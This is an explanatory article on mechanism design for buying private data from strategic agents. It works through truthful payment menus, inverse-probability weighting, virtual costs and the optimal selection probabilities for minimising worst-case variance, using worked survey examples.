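# Buying private data from strategic agents: who joins, who is selected and what the estimate is worth

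## What is the difficulty in paying people for private data?

Researchers, governments and companies often want to know the average of something people would rather keep private, such as their weight, income or whether they have a particular illness. Buying data from strategic agents is a topic in mechanism design, the field between economics and computer science that designs rules for people who act in their own interest. The analyst, such as a survey office, firm or online platform, collects the data, makes the payments and computes the estimate. An agent is a person who holds one piece of data. Sharing it means giving up some time, convenience or privacy, and only the agent knows how much.

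*Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a public health office that wants to know the average weight of a population. Driver's licence records hold fairly accurate heights and ages, but weight changes over time and many people dislike disclosing it. The office has to ask people, and those who answer will tend to be of healthy weight. In Australia's health survey, the nonresponse rate for the body-mass-index module rose from 26.8% in 2014–15 to 33.8% in 2017–18, according to the review *Rising prevalence of BMI ≥40 kg/m2*. If the people who refuse weigh much the same as those who answer, the office loses only some precision, but if they weigh more, its average will be too low, and it has no way to check because it doesn't have their weights.

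Payment can persuade people to share data they would otherwise withhold. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) was the first paper to treat the purchase of private data as an auction, in which people state what their privacy is worth to them. *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* (Roth and Schoenebeck, 2012) derived the survey payments that give the most precise unbiased estimate for a fixed budget.

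### The model and the order of events

Each agent has a data point x and a cost c, measured in money. The data point may be a number, such as a weight, or a yes/no answer coded as 1 or 0, in which case the population average is the share of people who would answer yes. The analyst knows how costs are distributed in the population, perhaps from earlier surveys, but not how costs and data are related. Heavy people may want more money than light people, or less, or weight and cost may be unrelated. Statisticians who deal with nonresponse usually assume some form for this relationship or fill in the missing values. Roth and Schoenebeck assume nothing about it and rely on payments to bring in the people an unpaid survey would miss.

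Agents can lie about their cost but not about their data. This fits cases where the analyst can check the data on receipt, with a scale, a blood test or a medical record. Agents care about their payment minus their cost, not about what the estimate turns out to be. The analyst's budget limits expected spending, so actual spending may be slightly above or below it. Throughout, the budget per person means expected total payments divided by the number of people in the population, including those who receive nothing.

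Events then run in this order:

1. The analyst publishes a menu, a list of pairs, each with a payment P and a selection probability A.
2. Each agent reads the menu and decides whether to join.
3. An agent who joins states a cost c, which determines the pair P(c) and A(c). Picking a pair straight from the menu comes to the same thing.
4. The analyst selects the agent at random, with probability A(c).
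5. A selected agent hands over x and receives P(c). An agent who joined but missed selection keeps the data and receives nothing.
6. The analyst computes the estimate from the data bought.

An agent whose true cost is c and who states c′ therefore expects to gain A(c′) × (P(c′) − c).

Chen and colleagues work through an example using the weight survey. Half the population has a cost of $0, a quarter has a cost of $4 and a quarter has a cost of $8. The budget is $7 per person. The analyst takes a scale to a public place and posts two offers: a certain weighing for $7.20, or a four-in-five chance of a weighing for $8. People with a cost of $8 would lose 80 cents on the first offer and break even on the second. People with a cost of $0 expect to gain $7.20 from the first and $6.40 from the second. People with a cost of $4 expect to gain $3.20 from either, and Chen and colleagues have them choose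 the first. Three quarters of the population then receive $7.20 and four fifths of the remaining quarter receive $8, so the average payment is exactly $7 per person.

Joining is the agent's decision, selection is the analyst's random draw, and an agent is paid if and only if selected. Roth and Schoenebeck, and Chen and colleagues, could treat joining as automatic because in their mechanisms the payment always covers the stated cost. In *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2021) let agents choose whether to join and attach other gains and losses to that choice, so they have to track the participation rate θ, the share of the population that joins.

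Suppose that 700 people out of 1,000 join and the analyst randomly selects half of them, paying for 350 data points. The analyst can correct for the 350 who joined but weren't selected, because the analyst set the odds of selection. The other 300 chose not to join, for reasons that may be related to x, and knowing the odds of selection doesn't help the analyst correct for their absence.

### What a single price buys

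The error of an estimate comes from bias and variance. Over many runs of the same survey, bias is the distance between the average estimate and the true value, and variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. If the population grows and the budget per person stays the same, variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the population size, but bias does not change.

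The simplest scheme offers everybody the same take-it-or-leave-it price, and a small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, x is a yes/no answer, and the budget is 0.5 per person. The average cost is 1.5, so even an analyst who could see every agent's cost and pay exactly that amount could afford data from only a third of the population.

At a price p between 1 and 2, people with costs below p accept. They make up a share p − 1 of the population, so spending per person is p × (p − 1). Setting this equal to 0.5 gives p = (1 + √3)/2, or about 1.37, which 37% of people accept.

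Now suppose that x is 1 exactly when an agent's cost is above 1.5. Half the population has x = 1, so the true average is 0.5. Everyone who accepts has a cost below 1.37 and therefore x = 0, so the estimate is 0 whether the survey covers a thousand people or ten million. Its variance is also 0, so every repetition of the survey would return the same wrong number and the analyst would see no sign of trouble. If x were instead 1 for costs below 1.5, the estimate would be 1 and the true average would still be 0.5. The single price gives the right answer on average only when cost and data are unrelated.

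The analyst cannot tell from the data which of these cases holds. The sample would be all zeros if nobody in the population had x = 1, and also if everyone in the 63% who refused had x = 1. So the true average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.63.

Roth and Schoenebeck note that any fixed payment below the highest cost in the population leaves a biased sample, and that nobody wants to avoid this bias by paying every respondent a million dollars. Chen and Zheng (2018) explain in *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* that a price above everyone's cost soon exhausts the budget and leaves a small sample. In the example, paying everybody 2 would cost four times the analyst's budget.

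The analyst can get around this by offering the price of 2 to one person in four, chosen at random. All of them accept, so spending averages 0.5 per person across the population, and the sample is representative whatever the link between cost and data. However, the analyst buys data from only 25% of people, compared with 37% at the single price of 1.37. If costs were visible, the analyst could buy a representative sample of a third of people, so hidden costs shrink that sample by a quarter. Asking people for their costs and paying what they report would not recover the loss, because people would overstate their costs unless the menu made honesty their best choice.

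### Weighting by the chance of selection

The sample does not have to be representative for the estimate to be right. The analyst can buy more often from cheap agents than from expensive ones and correct for it afterwards, provided the analyst knows each agent's chance of selection. Survey offices do this routinely. *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (2024) describes how statistical agencies supply weights with their data, based on the inverse of each respondent's probability of selection and adjusted for nonresponse and other gaps. The inverse-probability estimator, also known as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, divides each bought data point by its selection probability, adds up the results and divides by n, the number of people in the whole population:

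estimate = (1/n) × (sum of x/A(c) over all data bought)

An agent whom the analyst does not select contributes 0 to the sum. Two lines show that the estimate is unbiased:

expected contribution of one agent = A(c) × x/A(c) + (1 − A(c)) × 0 = x

expected estimate = (1/n) × (sum of x over everyone) = the population average

The result holds for any relationship between cost and data, because the calculation doesn't use that relationship. It also holds if agents misstate their costs, as long as the analyst divides by the probability that actually applied to each agent. Misstated costs distort the budget and the variance instead.

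The calculation does require A(c) to be above zero for everyone. If A(c) = 0 for some agents, their expected contribution is 0 whatever their x, so the expected estimate falls short by their part of the average. As Chen and Zheng put it, the analyst never learns these people's values and so cannot produce an unbiased estimate. The single price of 1.37 is an example, with A(c) = 1 for costs below 1.37 and A(c) = 0 above.

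In the same example with 3,000 people, the analyst now offers each person a choice between a one-in-three chance of selling for 1.80 and a one-in-five chance of selling for 2. An agent with a cost of 1.2 expects to gain 0.20 from the lower price and 0.16 from the higher. An agent with a cost of 1.8 expects to gain nothing from the lower price and 0.04 from the higher. The two offers are worth the same to an agent with a cost of 1.5, so the half of the population with lower costs picks 1.80 and the other half picks 2. On average, the analyst buys 500 data points for 900 and 300 for 600, a total of 1,500, or 0.5 per person.

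If x is again 1 exactly when cost exceeds 1.5, the analyst holds 500 zeros and 300 ones. Their plain average is 0.375. The inverse-probability estimator counts each 1 five times and divides by 3,000, which gives the true value, 0.5.

The correction has a cost in variance. For agents drawn independently from a large population, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (average of x²/A(c) over the population − the square of the true average)

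In the example, the variance is 2.25/3,000, a standard deviation of about 0.027. The variance rises quickly when A(c) is small. An agent with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection gets a weight of 100, so that agent's answer moves the estimate as much as a hundred answers from people who were certain to sell. Raising A(c) for expensive agents lowers their weights but uses money that could have bought more data from cheap ones. Roth and Schoenebeck point out that the inverse-probability estimator is the only unbiased estimator that is a weighted sum of the data, so an analyst who wants such an estimator can change the selection probabilities and the payments but not the formula.

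The variance also depends on x, which the analyst does not know in advance. If everyone's answer is no, the variance is zero under any menu. Roth and Schoenebeck therefore judge a menu by its worst-case variance, the largest variance over all links between cost and data that fit the known distribution of costs. By that measure the two-offer menu does no better than offering a price of 2 to a random quarter of the population, because both have a variance of 3/n in their worst case, when everyone's answer is yes. So a menu that favours agents with low costs is not automatically an improvement, and the analyst still has to work out how steeply the chance of selection should fall with cost.

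### When the cost is a loss of privacy

Ghosh and Roth explain where the sum c comes from by tying it to differential privacy, a mathematical definition of how much a published result can reveal about one person. According to the book *Differential Privacy* (2024), Apple, Meta, Google and LinkedIn have adopted it, and the US government used it for its 2020 census release. A randomised computation is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is roughly 1 + ε for small ε. With ε = 0.1, if an insurer had a 5% chance of turning someone down without their data, the chance with it is at most about 5.5%. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires the analyst to add more random noise to the result.

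Differential privacy limits how much the use of someone's data can change the chances of anything that later happens to them, to a factor of at most about 1 + ε. The use of their data can therefore lower their expected future well-being by at most a share of about ε. Ghosh and Roth accordingly model the loss as v × ε, where v is a personal value for privacy. Someone with v = 200 would want about 20 to take part at ε = 0.1. Pai and Roth (2013) call this assumption naive in their survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design*. They report the objection that differential privacy supports v × ε as an upper limit on the loss, but gives little reason to think that the loss is that large. A payment of v × ε would still cover whatever the person loses, but the proof that nobody gains by overstating v assumes losses of exactly v × ε and may not hold if the true losses are smaller.

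## What payments make people state their true cost?

Suppose for now that everyone takes part as long as the payment covers their cost, and that joining has no other costs or benefits. If the analyst pays exactly the stated cost, an agent can gain only by overstating it. If the chance of selection didn't depend on the stated cost, everyone would state the highest figure the analyst accepts.

Buying less often from people who state high costs reduces the exaggeration but doesn't end it. Suppose no cost is below 1 and the analyst buys from an agent who states c′ with probability 1/c′², paying c′. An agent whose true cost is 2 makes no profit by stating 2. Stating 3 brings a profit of 1 with probability 1/9, an average of 0.11. Stating 4 brings an average of 0.125, and stating 5 brings 0.12. This agent does best to state 4, and under this scheme every agent does best to state double their true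 cost.

Roth and Schoenebeck use the same selection probability in an example where agents do best by stating their true cost. The analyst buys with probability 1/c², where c is the stated cost, and pays 2c. The agent with a cost of 2 now expects to gain 0.50 by stating 2, 0.44 by stating 3 and nothing by stating 1. The analyst has to pay people more than their costs to get honest answers, and how much more depends on how the selection probability changes with the stated cost.

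### Why the chance of selection cannot rise with cost

A mechanism is truthful if, for every true cost c and every other cost c′ that the agent might state,

A(c) × (P(c) − c) ≥ A(c′) × (P(c′) − c)

Take two agents, one with a low cost L and one with a high cost H. Neither should gain by stating the other's cost:

A(L) × (P(L) − L) ≥ A(H) × (P(H) − L)

A(H) × (P(H) − H) ≥ A(L) × (P(L) − H)

When Roth and Schoenebeck add the two inequalities, the payments cancel and leave

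(H − L) × (A(L) − A(H)) ≥ 0

H is larger than L, so A(L) must be at least as large as A(H). A truthful mechanism can therefore never buy more often from people with higher costs than from people with lower costs.

For example, suppose an analyst wants to buy with certainty from people whose cost is 8 and with probability one half from people whose cost is 4. The first group will report their true cost only if their payment is at least 4 more than half the payment to the second group. The second group will do so only if the payment to the first group is at most 2 more than half their own, so no payments satisfy both conditions.

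### The cheapest truthful payment

Let U(c) be the expected gain of an honest agent with cost c, which is A(c) × (P(c) − c), and compare this agent with a neighbour whose cost is slightly higher, c + h. The agent could state c + h. That would bring the neighbour's expected gain plus an extra h each time the analyst buys, because the agent loses h less by selling. Honesty must be worth at least as much:

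U(c) ≥ U(c + h) + h × A(c + h)

The neighbour could also state c, so

U(c + h) ≥ U(c) − h × A(c)

Together these mean that when cost rises by h, the expected gain falls by at least h × A(c + h) and at most h × A(c). As h shrinks, the two limits meet, and the gain falls at the rate A(c). If C is the highest cost in the population, adding up these falls between c and C gives

U(c) = U(C) + ∫ A(z) dz, with the integral running from c to C

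Any gain left to the most expensive agents raises everyone else's gain by the same amount, so the analyst saves money by setting U(C) to zero and paying those agents exactly C. Replacing U(c) by A(c) × (P(c) − c) and rearranging gives the payment:

P(c) = c + (1/A(c)) × ∫ A(z) dz, again from c to C

Chen and colleagues derive this formula using the envelope theorem, a standard result on maximisation. The formula also rules out large lies when A is non-increasing. An agent who overstates, claiming c′ instead of c, expects to gain U(c′) + (c′ − c) × A(c′). An honest agent expects U(c′) plus the integral of A from c to c′. Since A is at least A(c′) throughout that range, honesty is at least as good. A similar argument covers understating. The analyst can therefore choose any positive, non-increasing A and use the formula to set the payments. This argument does not determine which A gives the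 most precise estimate.

The method comes from *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981), which studies a seller with one object and several possible buyers whose willingness to pay the seller doesn't know. An analyst buying data faces the reverse problem, as a buyer who doesn't know the sellers' costs.

The formula gives the prices in the earlier example, where costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. If the analyst buys from everyone with probability 1/4, the integral is (2 − c)/4, so everyone's payment is c + (2 − c) = 2. The menu with two offers has A = 1/3 for costs below 1.5 and A = 1/5 above. For the lower half, the integral is (1.5 − c)/3 + 0.5/5, and multiplying by 3 and adding c gives a payment of 1.80. If the analyst bought more often from the upper half, the lower half would need a payment above 1.80, because they would gain more by overstating their costs.

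### Stating a cost or choosing from a menu

Suppose the analyst publishes every pair P(c) and A(c) and lets each agent choose one. Agents have the same options as when they state a cost, and truthfulness means that the pair meant for each agent is among that agent's best options. The analyst can therefore turn any mechanism that asks for costs into a menu. Economists call this the taxation principle.

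The analyst can also turn any menu into a scheme that asks people for their costs and gives each person the pair that someone with the reported cost would choose from the menu. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a lie could only bring a pair the person would have passed over. Economists call this the revelation principle. Chen and colleagues point out that a menu never needs more pairs than there are different costs in the population, and suggest that a menu may be more natural for a survey.

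Roth and Schoenebeck prove that a third form gives the same selection probabilities and expected payments. The analyst asks for a cost, then draws a random price that is at least c with probability A(c), and buys at that price only if it covers the stated cost. Because the stated cost doesn't affect the price, a lie can only make the agent miss a sale above their true cost or make one below it. The analyst still has to ask for the cost, because the inverse-probability estimator uses A(c) to compute the weights.

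In the third form, where the price is drawn at random, people do best to sell whenever the price covers their cost, whatever their attitude to risk. In a menu of lotteries, honesty is best only on average, so someone who dislikes risk may prefer a different pair from the one the analyst intended.

### What the analyst in effect pays

To plan a budget, the analyst needs to know what each selection probability costs. Let F(c) be the share of the population with a cost of at most c, and f(c) the density of costs at c. Average spending per person is the average of A(c) × P(c). Putting in the payment formula splits this into two parts:

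average of c × A(c) + average of (∫ A(z) dz from c to C)

In the second part, A(z) counts once for every agent whose cost is below z, and those agents make up a share F(z) of the population. The second part is therefore the integral of A(z) × F(z) over all costs, which is the same as the average of A(c) × F(c)/f(c). Adding the parts together gives

expected spending per person = average of A(c) × (c + F(c)/f(c))

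The expression c + F(c)/f(c) is the virtual cost. The first term is what an agent with cost c loses by selling. The second is the extra money the buyer must pay agents with lower costs, because a better chance of selling at c tempts them more to claim c. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) uses the same expression for platforms that buy content from human creators, and *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) describes a buyer who chooses the suppliers with the lowest virtual costs. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026), a buyer decides how many samples to take from each seller, and the expected payment is that number multiplied by the virtual cost.

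When costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, F(c) is c − 1 and f(c) is 1, so the virtual cost is 2c − 1. It rises from 1 for agents with a cost of 1 to 3 for agents with a cost of 2. An agent with a cost of 2 is paid only 2, and the remaining 1 goes to agents with lower costs as higher payments. The average virtual cost is 2, compared with an average cost of 1.5, which is why hidden costs reduced the representative sample from a third of the population to a quarter.

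The average virtual cost always equals C, the highest cost in the population. An analyst who wants everyone's data for certain (A = 1 for everyone) has to offer each person C, so spending per person is C. In that case, spending per person also equals the average virtual cost.

Chen and colleagues show that the analyst can plan as if all costs were visible, by pretending to pay each agent exactly their virtual cost and looking for the best non-increasing A. Their proof assumes that virtual cost rises with cost, which is not always true. Chen and Zheng give the example of three equally common costs, 1, 10 and 11, whose virtual costs are 1, 19 and 13. Using virtual cost alone, the analyst would buy more often from people with a cost of 11 than from people with a cost of 10, which no truthful mechanism can do. Chen and Zheng average 19 and 13 to get 16 and treat both groups alike.

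### The weight survey in numbers

When costs take only a few values, sums replace the integrals. Number the costs from lowest to highest, c₁ to cₘ, and let f(cᵢ) be the share of people with cost cᵢ. Chen and colleagues build the payments from the top down. The most expensive group receives exactly its cost, and each cheaper group receives just enough to make the next group's offer no better than its own:

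P(cᵢ) = cᵢ + (1/A(cᵢ)) × (sum of A(cⱼ) × (cⱼ − cⱼ₋₁) over all j above i)

virtual cost of cᵢ = cᵢ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) × F(cᵢ₋₁)/f(cᵢ)

The last term is zero for the lowest cost. In the weight survey, half the population has a cost of $0, a quarter $4 and a quarter $8. The analyst buys for certain from the first two groups and with probability 4/5 from the third. People with a cost of $8 receive $8 if the analyst buys from them. People with a cost of $0 or $4 receive $4 + (4/5) × $4 = $7.20, so two offers are enough for the three groups.

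The virtual cost is 0 for the $0 group, 4 + 4 × (1/2)/(1/4) = 12 for the $4 group, and 8 + 4 × (3/4)/(1/4) = 20 for the $8 group. Counting people gives the same figures. There are two people with a cost of $0 for each person with a cost of $4. Buying for certain from the person with a cost of $4, instead of not at all, means paying that person $4 and each of the other two $4 more, a total of $12. There are three people with lower costs for each person with a cost of $8, and each of those three must receive $4 more, so the total is 8 + 12 = 20.

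| Cost | Share of people | Gain from a certain $7.20 | Gain from a 4/5 chance of $8 | Spending per person in the population | Virtual cost | Share × A × virtual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/2 | $7.20 | $6.40 | $3.60 | 0 | 0 |
| $4 | 1/4 | $3.20 | $3.20 | $1.80 | 12 | 3 |
| $8 | 1/4 | −$0.80 | $0 | $1.60 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | | | $7.00 | | 7 |

The two totals match, but each group's share differs between them. The $0 group receives more than half the money, although its virtual cost is zero. In the virtual-cost total, that money is counted under the groups whose presence on the menu makes it necessary.

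The tie in the second row comes from using the cheapest possible payments. If the certain offer fell by a cent, people with a cost of $4 would move to the lottery. At $7.20 they could choose either. If all of them took the lottery, spending would fall to $6.80 per person, and the estimate would remain unbiased as long as the analyst weighted each person by the offer they chose. The menu also works for people whose costs lie between the listed values. Chen and Zheng prove that such a person can be treated as having the next listed cost above their own. Someone with a cost of $5 would expect to gain $2.20 from the certain offer and $2.40 from the lottery, so they would choose the lottery, which is the offer meant for the $8 group.

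### Paying people for what their data adds

Paying people according to how useful their data is may seem fairer. Machine-learning researchers measure usefulness in several ways. The leave-one-out value of a contributor's data is the performance of a model or estimate with everyone's data, minus its performance without that contributor's. The Shapley value is the change in performance when the contributor's data is added, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

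In 2025, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy showed in *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* that leave-one-out and Shapley payments both reward people for misstating their costs. In one of their simulations, a buyer estimates an average from figures supplied by three sellers and decides how much to rely on each seller by weighing accuracy against stated costs. Each seller's cost rises with how much the buyer uses their figure. A seller with a true cost of 5 earns most by stating 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments.

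Under leave-one-out payments, a seller gains by overstating its cost when the buyer can turn to the other sellers. The buyer uses that seller less, which saves the seller money, but accuracy falls only a little because the others fill the gap. The payment depends on accuracy and not on the other sellers' extra costs, so it falls by less than the seller saves.

Fan and colleagues compare two payment rules that make sellers report their true costs. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment corrects the leave-one-out payment for the change in the other sellers' costs. Myerson's payment uses the formula above, but replaces the selection probability with the amount of data used. They show that Myerson's is the cheapest truthful payment.

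A similar problem would arise in the weight survey if the analyst paid people in proportion to their weight in the estimate, 1/A(c). With the same selection probabilities and spending of $7 per person, the analyst would offer people a choice between a certain $7 and a 4/5 chance of $8.75. People with a cost of $4 would expect to gain $3 from the first offer and $3.80 from the second, so they would claim a cost of $8. People with a cost of $0 would expect to gain $7 from either offer. If they took the certain $7, the analyst would spend the same money but collect data from 90% of the population instead of 95%.

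## How should the chance of being selected fall as cost rises?

The payment formula tells the analyst what to pay for any selection probability that is positive and never rises with cost, but it leaves open which one to choose. Everyone still takes part, so the inverse-probability estimator is unbiased whichever A the analyst picks, and the choice affects only the variance. The analyst wants the A with the smallest variance among those that fit the budget. Writing v(c) for the virtual cost and B̄ for the budget per person, the budget condition is

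average of A(c) × v(c) = B̄

### The worst link between cost and data

The analyst first rescales the data to lie between 0 and 1. If weights run from 40 to 240 kg, for example, the analyst subtracts 40 and divides by 200, and reverses this at the end. Multiplied by n, the variance is then

average of x²/A(c) − (average of x)²

The analyst doesn't know the data x, so they choose the selection rule A that minimises the worst-case variance. Chen and colleagues find this rule by imagining a game against an adversary who sees A and then assigns data to agents to make the variance as large as possible.

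The adversary has no use for values between 0 and 1. Take two agents with the same cost who both have x = 0.5, and change one to 0 and the other to 1. The average of x stays the same but the sum of the squares doubles, so the variance rises. The worst case therefore consists of yes/no answers, and the adversary only has to choose q(c), the share of agents with cost c whose answer is yes:

n × variance = average of q(c)/A(c) − (average of q)²

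Turning a few agents with cost c from no to yes raises the first term at the rate 1/A(c) and the second at the rate of twice the average of q. The adversary makes these agents answer yes if 1/A(c) is the larger of the two and no if it is the smaller. The average of q is at most 1, so if A is never above 1/2, a yes always adds at least as much as it takes away. The worst case is then a population in which everyone answers yes, and

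worst-case variance = (1/n) × (average of 1/A(c) − 1)

Buying from a random quarter of people gives a worst-case variance of (4 − 1)/n = 3/n, as found earlier. If the analyst buys from everyone, n times the variance is m − m², where m is the share of people who answer yes. This is at most 1/4, reached at m = 1/2. No menu can lower this maximum, because the formula treats the n people as a random draw from a much larger population.

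### The inverse-square-root rule

With a small budget, the analyst has to minimise the average of 1/A. Suppose the analyst raises A slightly, by h, for agents with cost c. Spending on each of them rises by v(c) × h, and 1/A falls by about h/A². Each extra unit of money therefore lowers 1/A by 1/(v × A²). If that figure were higher for some agents than for others, the analyst could move money towards them and lower the average. At the best A, v × A² is the same for everyone, which means that

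A(c) = α/√v(c)

An agent with four times the virtual cost is half as likely to be selected. The budget fixes α, and the average of 1/A follows:

α = B̄/(average of √v)

average of 1/A = (average of √v)²/B̄

Survey statisticians use a similar rule, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1934. In the version given in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), an analyst who samples from several groups should take observations from each in proportion to the group's share of the population times the spread of its answers, divided by the square root of the cost of one observation. If all groups have the same spread, the analyst samples each person at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of the cost. An analyst who buys data from strategic agents uses virtual cost instead.

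The square root lies halfway between two simpler policies. One gives everyone the same probability, A = B̄/(average of v). The other makes A inversely proportional to virtual cost, A = B̄/v. The two are equally good, because the average of 1/A is (average of v)/B̄ under both. This explains why the two-offer menu from the first example did no better than buying from a random quarter. Its lower half has an average virtual cost of 1.5 and its upper half 2.5, so its probabilities of 1/3 and 1/5 are inversely proportional to virtual cost (0.5/1.5 and 0.5/2.5). They fall too steeply with cost, which is as bad as keeping them equal.

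In that example, with costs spread evenly between 1 and 2 and a budget of 0.5 per person, the virtual cost is 2c − 1. The average of √(2c − 1) is √3 − 1/3, or about 1.399, so α = 0.5/1.399 and

A(c) = 0.357/√(2c − 1)

The payment formula needs the integral of A from c to 2. The integral of 1/√(2z − 1) over that range is √3 − √(2c − 1), so

P(c) = c + √(2c − 1) × (√3 − √(2c − 1)) = 1 − c + √(3(2c − 1))

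| Cost | Virtual cost | Selection probability | Payment | Weight, 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.357 | 1.73 | 2.80 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.253 | 1.95 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.206 | 2.00 | 4.85 |

The worst-case variance is 2.91/n, compared with 3/n for equal probabilities. In a survey of 3,000 people, the analyst expects to buy about 785 data points instead of 750, and the worst-case standard deviation falls from 0.0316 to 0.0312. A menu with only two offers achieves most of this reduction in variance. If the analyst offers a 29.1% chance of selling for 1.89 and a 22.5% chance of selling for 2, the two halves of the population choose different offers, as before, and the worst-case variance is 2.94/n.

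Roth and Schoenebeck also let the analyst choose how many people to approach. If approaching people is free, the analyst can halve everyone's chance of being selected and approach twice as many people for the same money, which leaves the average of 1/A, divided by n, unchanged. If each approach costs something, such as postage, the analyst should approach fewer people and select each with a higher probability, at least until the cheapest agents are certain to be selected.

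### What changes with a larger budget

The rule in this form relies on A being at most 1/2. In the example, the cheapest agents pass that level when the budget per person exceeds 0.70. Chen and colleagues solve the problem for every budget, assuming that virtual cost rises with cost. Their result has these regimes:

- If B̄ is at most half of √(lowest virtual cost) × (average of √v), the inverse-square-root rule applies to everyone.
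- If B̄ is at least half of the highest virtual cost, everyone has the same probability, which is B̄/(average of v), or 1 if that is smaller.
- In between, agents with virtual costs up to some level v* share one probability, and above v* the probability is again a constant divided by √v.

Giving agents with different costs the same probability of being selected is called pooling. In the example, the boundaries are 0.70 and 1.5, and a budget of 2 is enough to buy everyone's data. With a budget of 1, agents with costs below 1.41 have a 55% chance of selling for 1.93. Above 1.41, the chance falls gradually to 43% for agents with a cost of 2, who receive 2 if they sell.

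Chen and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the boundary v* is roughly 2B̄ when the average virtual cost is at least half the highest. In the example with a budget of 1, v* is 1.83.

To see why pooling appears, suppose the analyst has a budget of 1 and keeps to the inverse-square-root rule, which selects the cheapest agents with probability 0.715 and the most expensive with probability 0.413. If everyone answers yes, a yes from one of the cheapest agents adds only 1.40 to the first term of the variance but 2 to the second. The adversary therefore does better by making the cheap agents answer no. Their data then contributes zeros to the estimate whether or not the analyst buys it, so paying for it does not reduce the variance.

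The analyst would respond by moving money from cheap agents to expensive ones. If the analyst moved too much, the adversary would switch the cheap agents' answers back to yes. In equilibrium, the adversary gains nothing by changing the cheap agents' answers in either direction. This requires 1/A to equal twice the average of q for every cheap agent, so they all have the same A.

The analyst must also have no reason to shift spending between agents in the pool. If q is known, the best A is proportional to √(q/v), which is the same for everyone in the pool only if q rises in proportion to v. In the example with a budget of 1, the share of yes answers rises from 55% among agents with a cost of 1 to 100% among agents with a cost of 1.41, and all agents with higher costs answer yes. The share over the whole population is 90.6%, so the pooled probability is 1/(2 × 0.906) = 0.55.

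Neither side can now improve on its choice, which proves that the analyst's A is the best. Any other A within the budget would have at least as large a variance against this q, so its worst-case variance could not be smaller. Chen and colleagues solve the game without requiring that A not rise with cost, but their solution meets that condition anyway.

The table compares three policies in the example. Each figure is the worst-case variance multiplied by n.

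| Budget per person | Best rule | Equal probabilities | Inverse square root, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.913 | 3.000 | 2.913 |
| 1 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.011 |
| 1.75 | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.365 |

With a budget of 1 or more, the inverse-square-root rule does worse than treating everyone alike.

### When the simpler rule is exactly right

The last column of the table gives the rule that Roth and Schoenebeck derived by minimising the average of 1/A at every budget. That average divided by n is an upper bound on the worst-case variance, and they prove that the bound exceeds the variance by at most 1/n. This gap hardly matters with a small budget, since the variance is several times 1/n, but with a large budget it can be bigger than the variance.

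Their rule is exactly optimal when it gives nobody a probability above 1/2, because the worst case is then a population in which everyone answers yes. It also agrees with Chen and colleagues' rule when the analyst can afford to buy from the pooled agents for certain. Both rules then give those agents a probability of 1 and everyone else a constant divided by √v. Chen and colleagues' proof contains this case, although they write that the two rules differ whenever the first gives anyone a probability above 1/2.

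The weight survey is such a case, since its menu always buys from the $0 and $4 groups but buys from the $8 group with probability 4/5. In the worst case, everyone in the $8 group and a third of the others have the highest possible weight and the rest have the lowest, which gives a variance of 0.3125/n. Spending the same money to buy from everyone with probability 7/8 gives a worst-case variance of 0.327/n. The regime with one probability for everyone would start at a budget of $10, half of the highest virtual cost, but $8 is already enough to buy all the data.

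Pooling also depends on how the analyst codes the answers. Roth and Schoenebeck remark that their bound becomes exact if the analyst records a yes as −1 and a no as 1. When estimating the share of yes answers, this is equivalent to subtracting 1/2 from each x before weighting it and adding 1/2 to the estimate. The square of x − 1/2 is 1/4 for both answers, so the adversary cannot change the first term of the variance. With this coding, the worst case is a population split equally between yes and no, which gives a variance of (average of 1/A)/(4n), and the inverse-square-root rule, capped at 1, is best at every budget.

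In the example with a budget of 0.5, this change lowers the worst-case variance from 2.91/n to 0.98/n, with the same payments to the same people. Choosing the best A instead of equal probabilities lowered it by only 0.09/n. But when cost and data are unrelated, the change lowers the variance only if more than a quarter of people would answer yes, so for a rare illness the analyst would do better to keep the answers as 0 and 1.

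### The rule applies to virtual costs

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues say that the analyst buys with a probability inversely proportional to the square root of an agent's cost. In their theorem, both this rule and the budget boundaries use virtual cost instead.

The difference matters most for the budget. Suppose an analyst in the running example used the actual costs, choosing A(c) = α/√c with α set so that the average of A(c) × c is 0.5. The probabilities would fall from 0.41 to 0.29 as cost rises, and truthful payments would come to 0.66 per person, 32% over budget. Scaling the probabilities down proportionally to fit the budget would give a worst-case variance of 2.92/n, barely worse than the best possible.

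### When virtual cost does not rise steadily

*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* calls the assumption that virtual cost never falls as cost rises "customary". The assumption often fails when the analyst works with a list of actual costs instead of a smooth distribution. Each entry's virtual cost depends on the gap between it and the entry below, so virtual cost can fall when a large gap is followed by a small one. Chen and Zheng therefore derive a rule for any list of costs. In their version, the n people are the whole population whose average the analyst wants, so buying everyone's data would leave no error. A yes answer can then never reduce the variance, so the worst case is always a population in which everyone answers yes, and the inverse-square-root rule, capped at 1, is the best at every budget.

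They replace the virtual costs with averages in two steps:

1. For each cost on the list, take the average virtual cost over every run of consecutive costs that starts there, and keep the smallest of these averages.
2. Go through the list from the lowest cost to the highest, replacing each figure with the largest one so far.

With the equally common costs of 1, 10 and 11 from the earlier example, the virtual costs are 1, 19 and 13. For the cost of 10, the first step compares 19 with 16, the average of 19 and 13, and keeps 16. This gives 1, 16 and 13, and the second step raises the 13 to 16.

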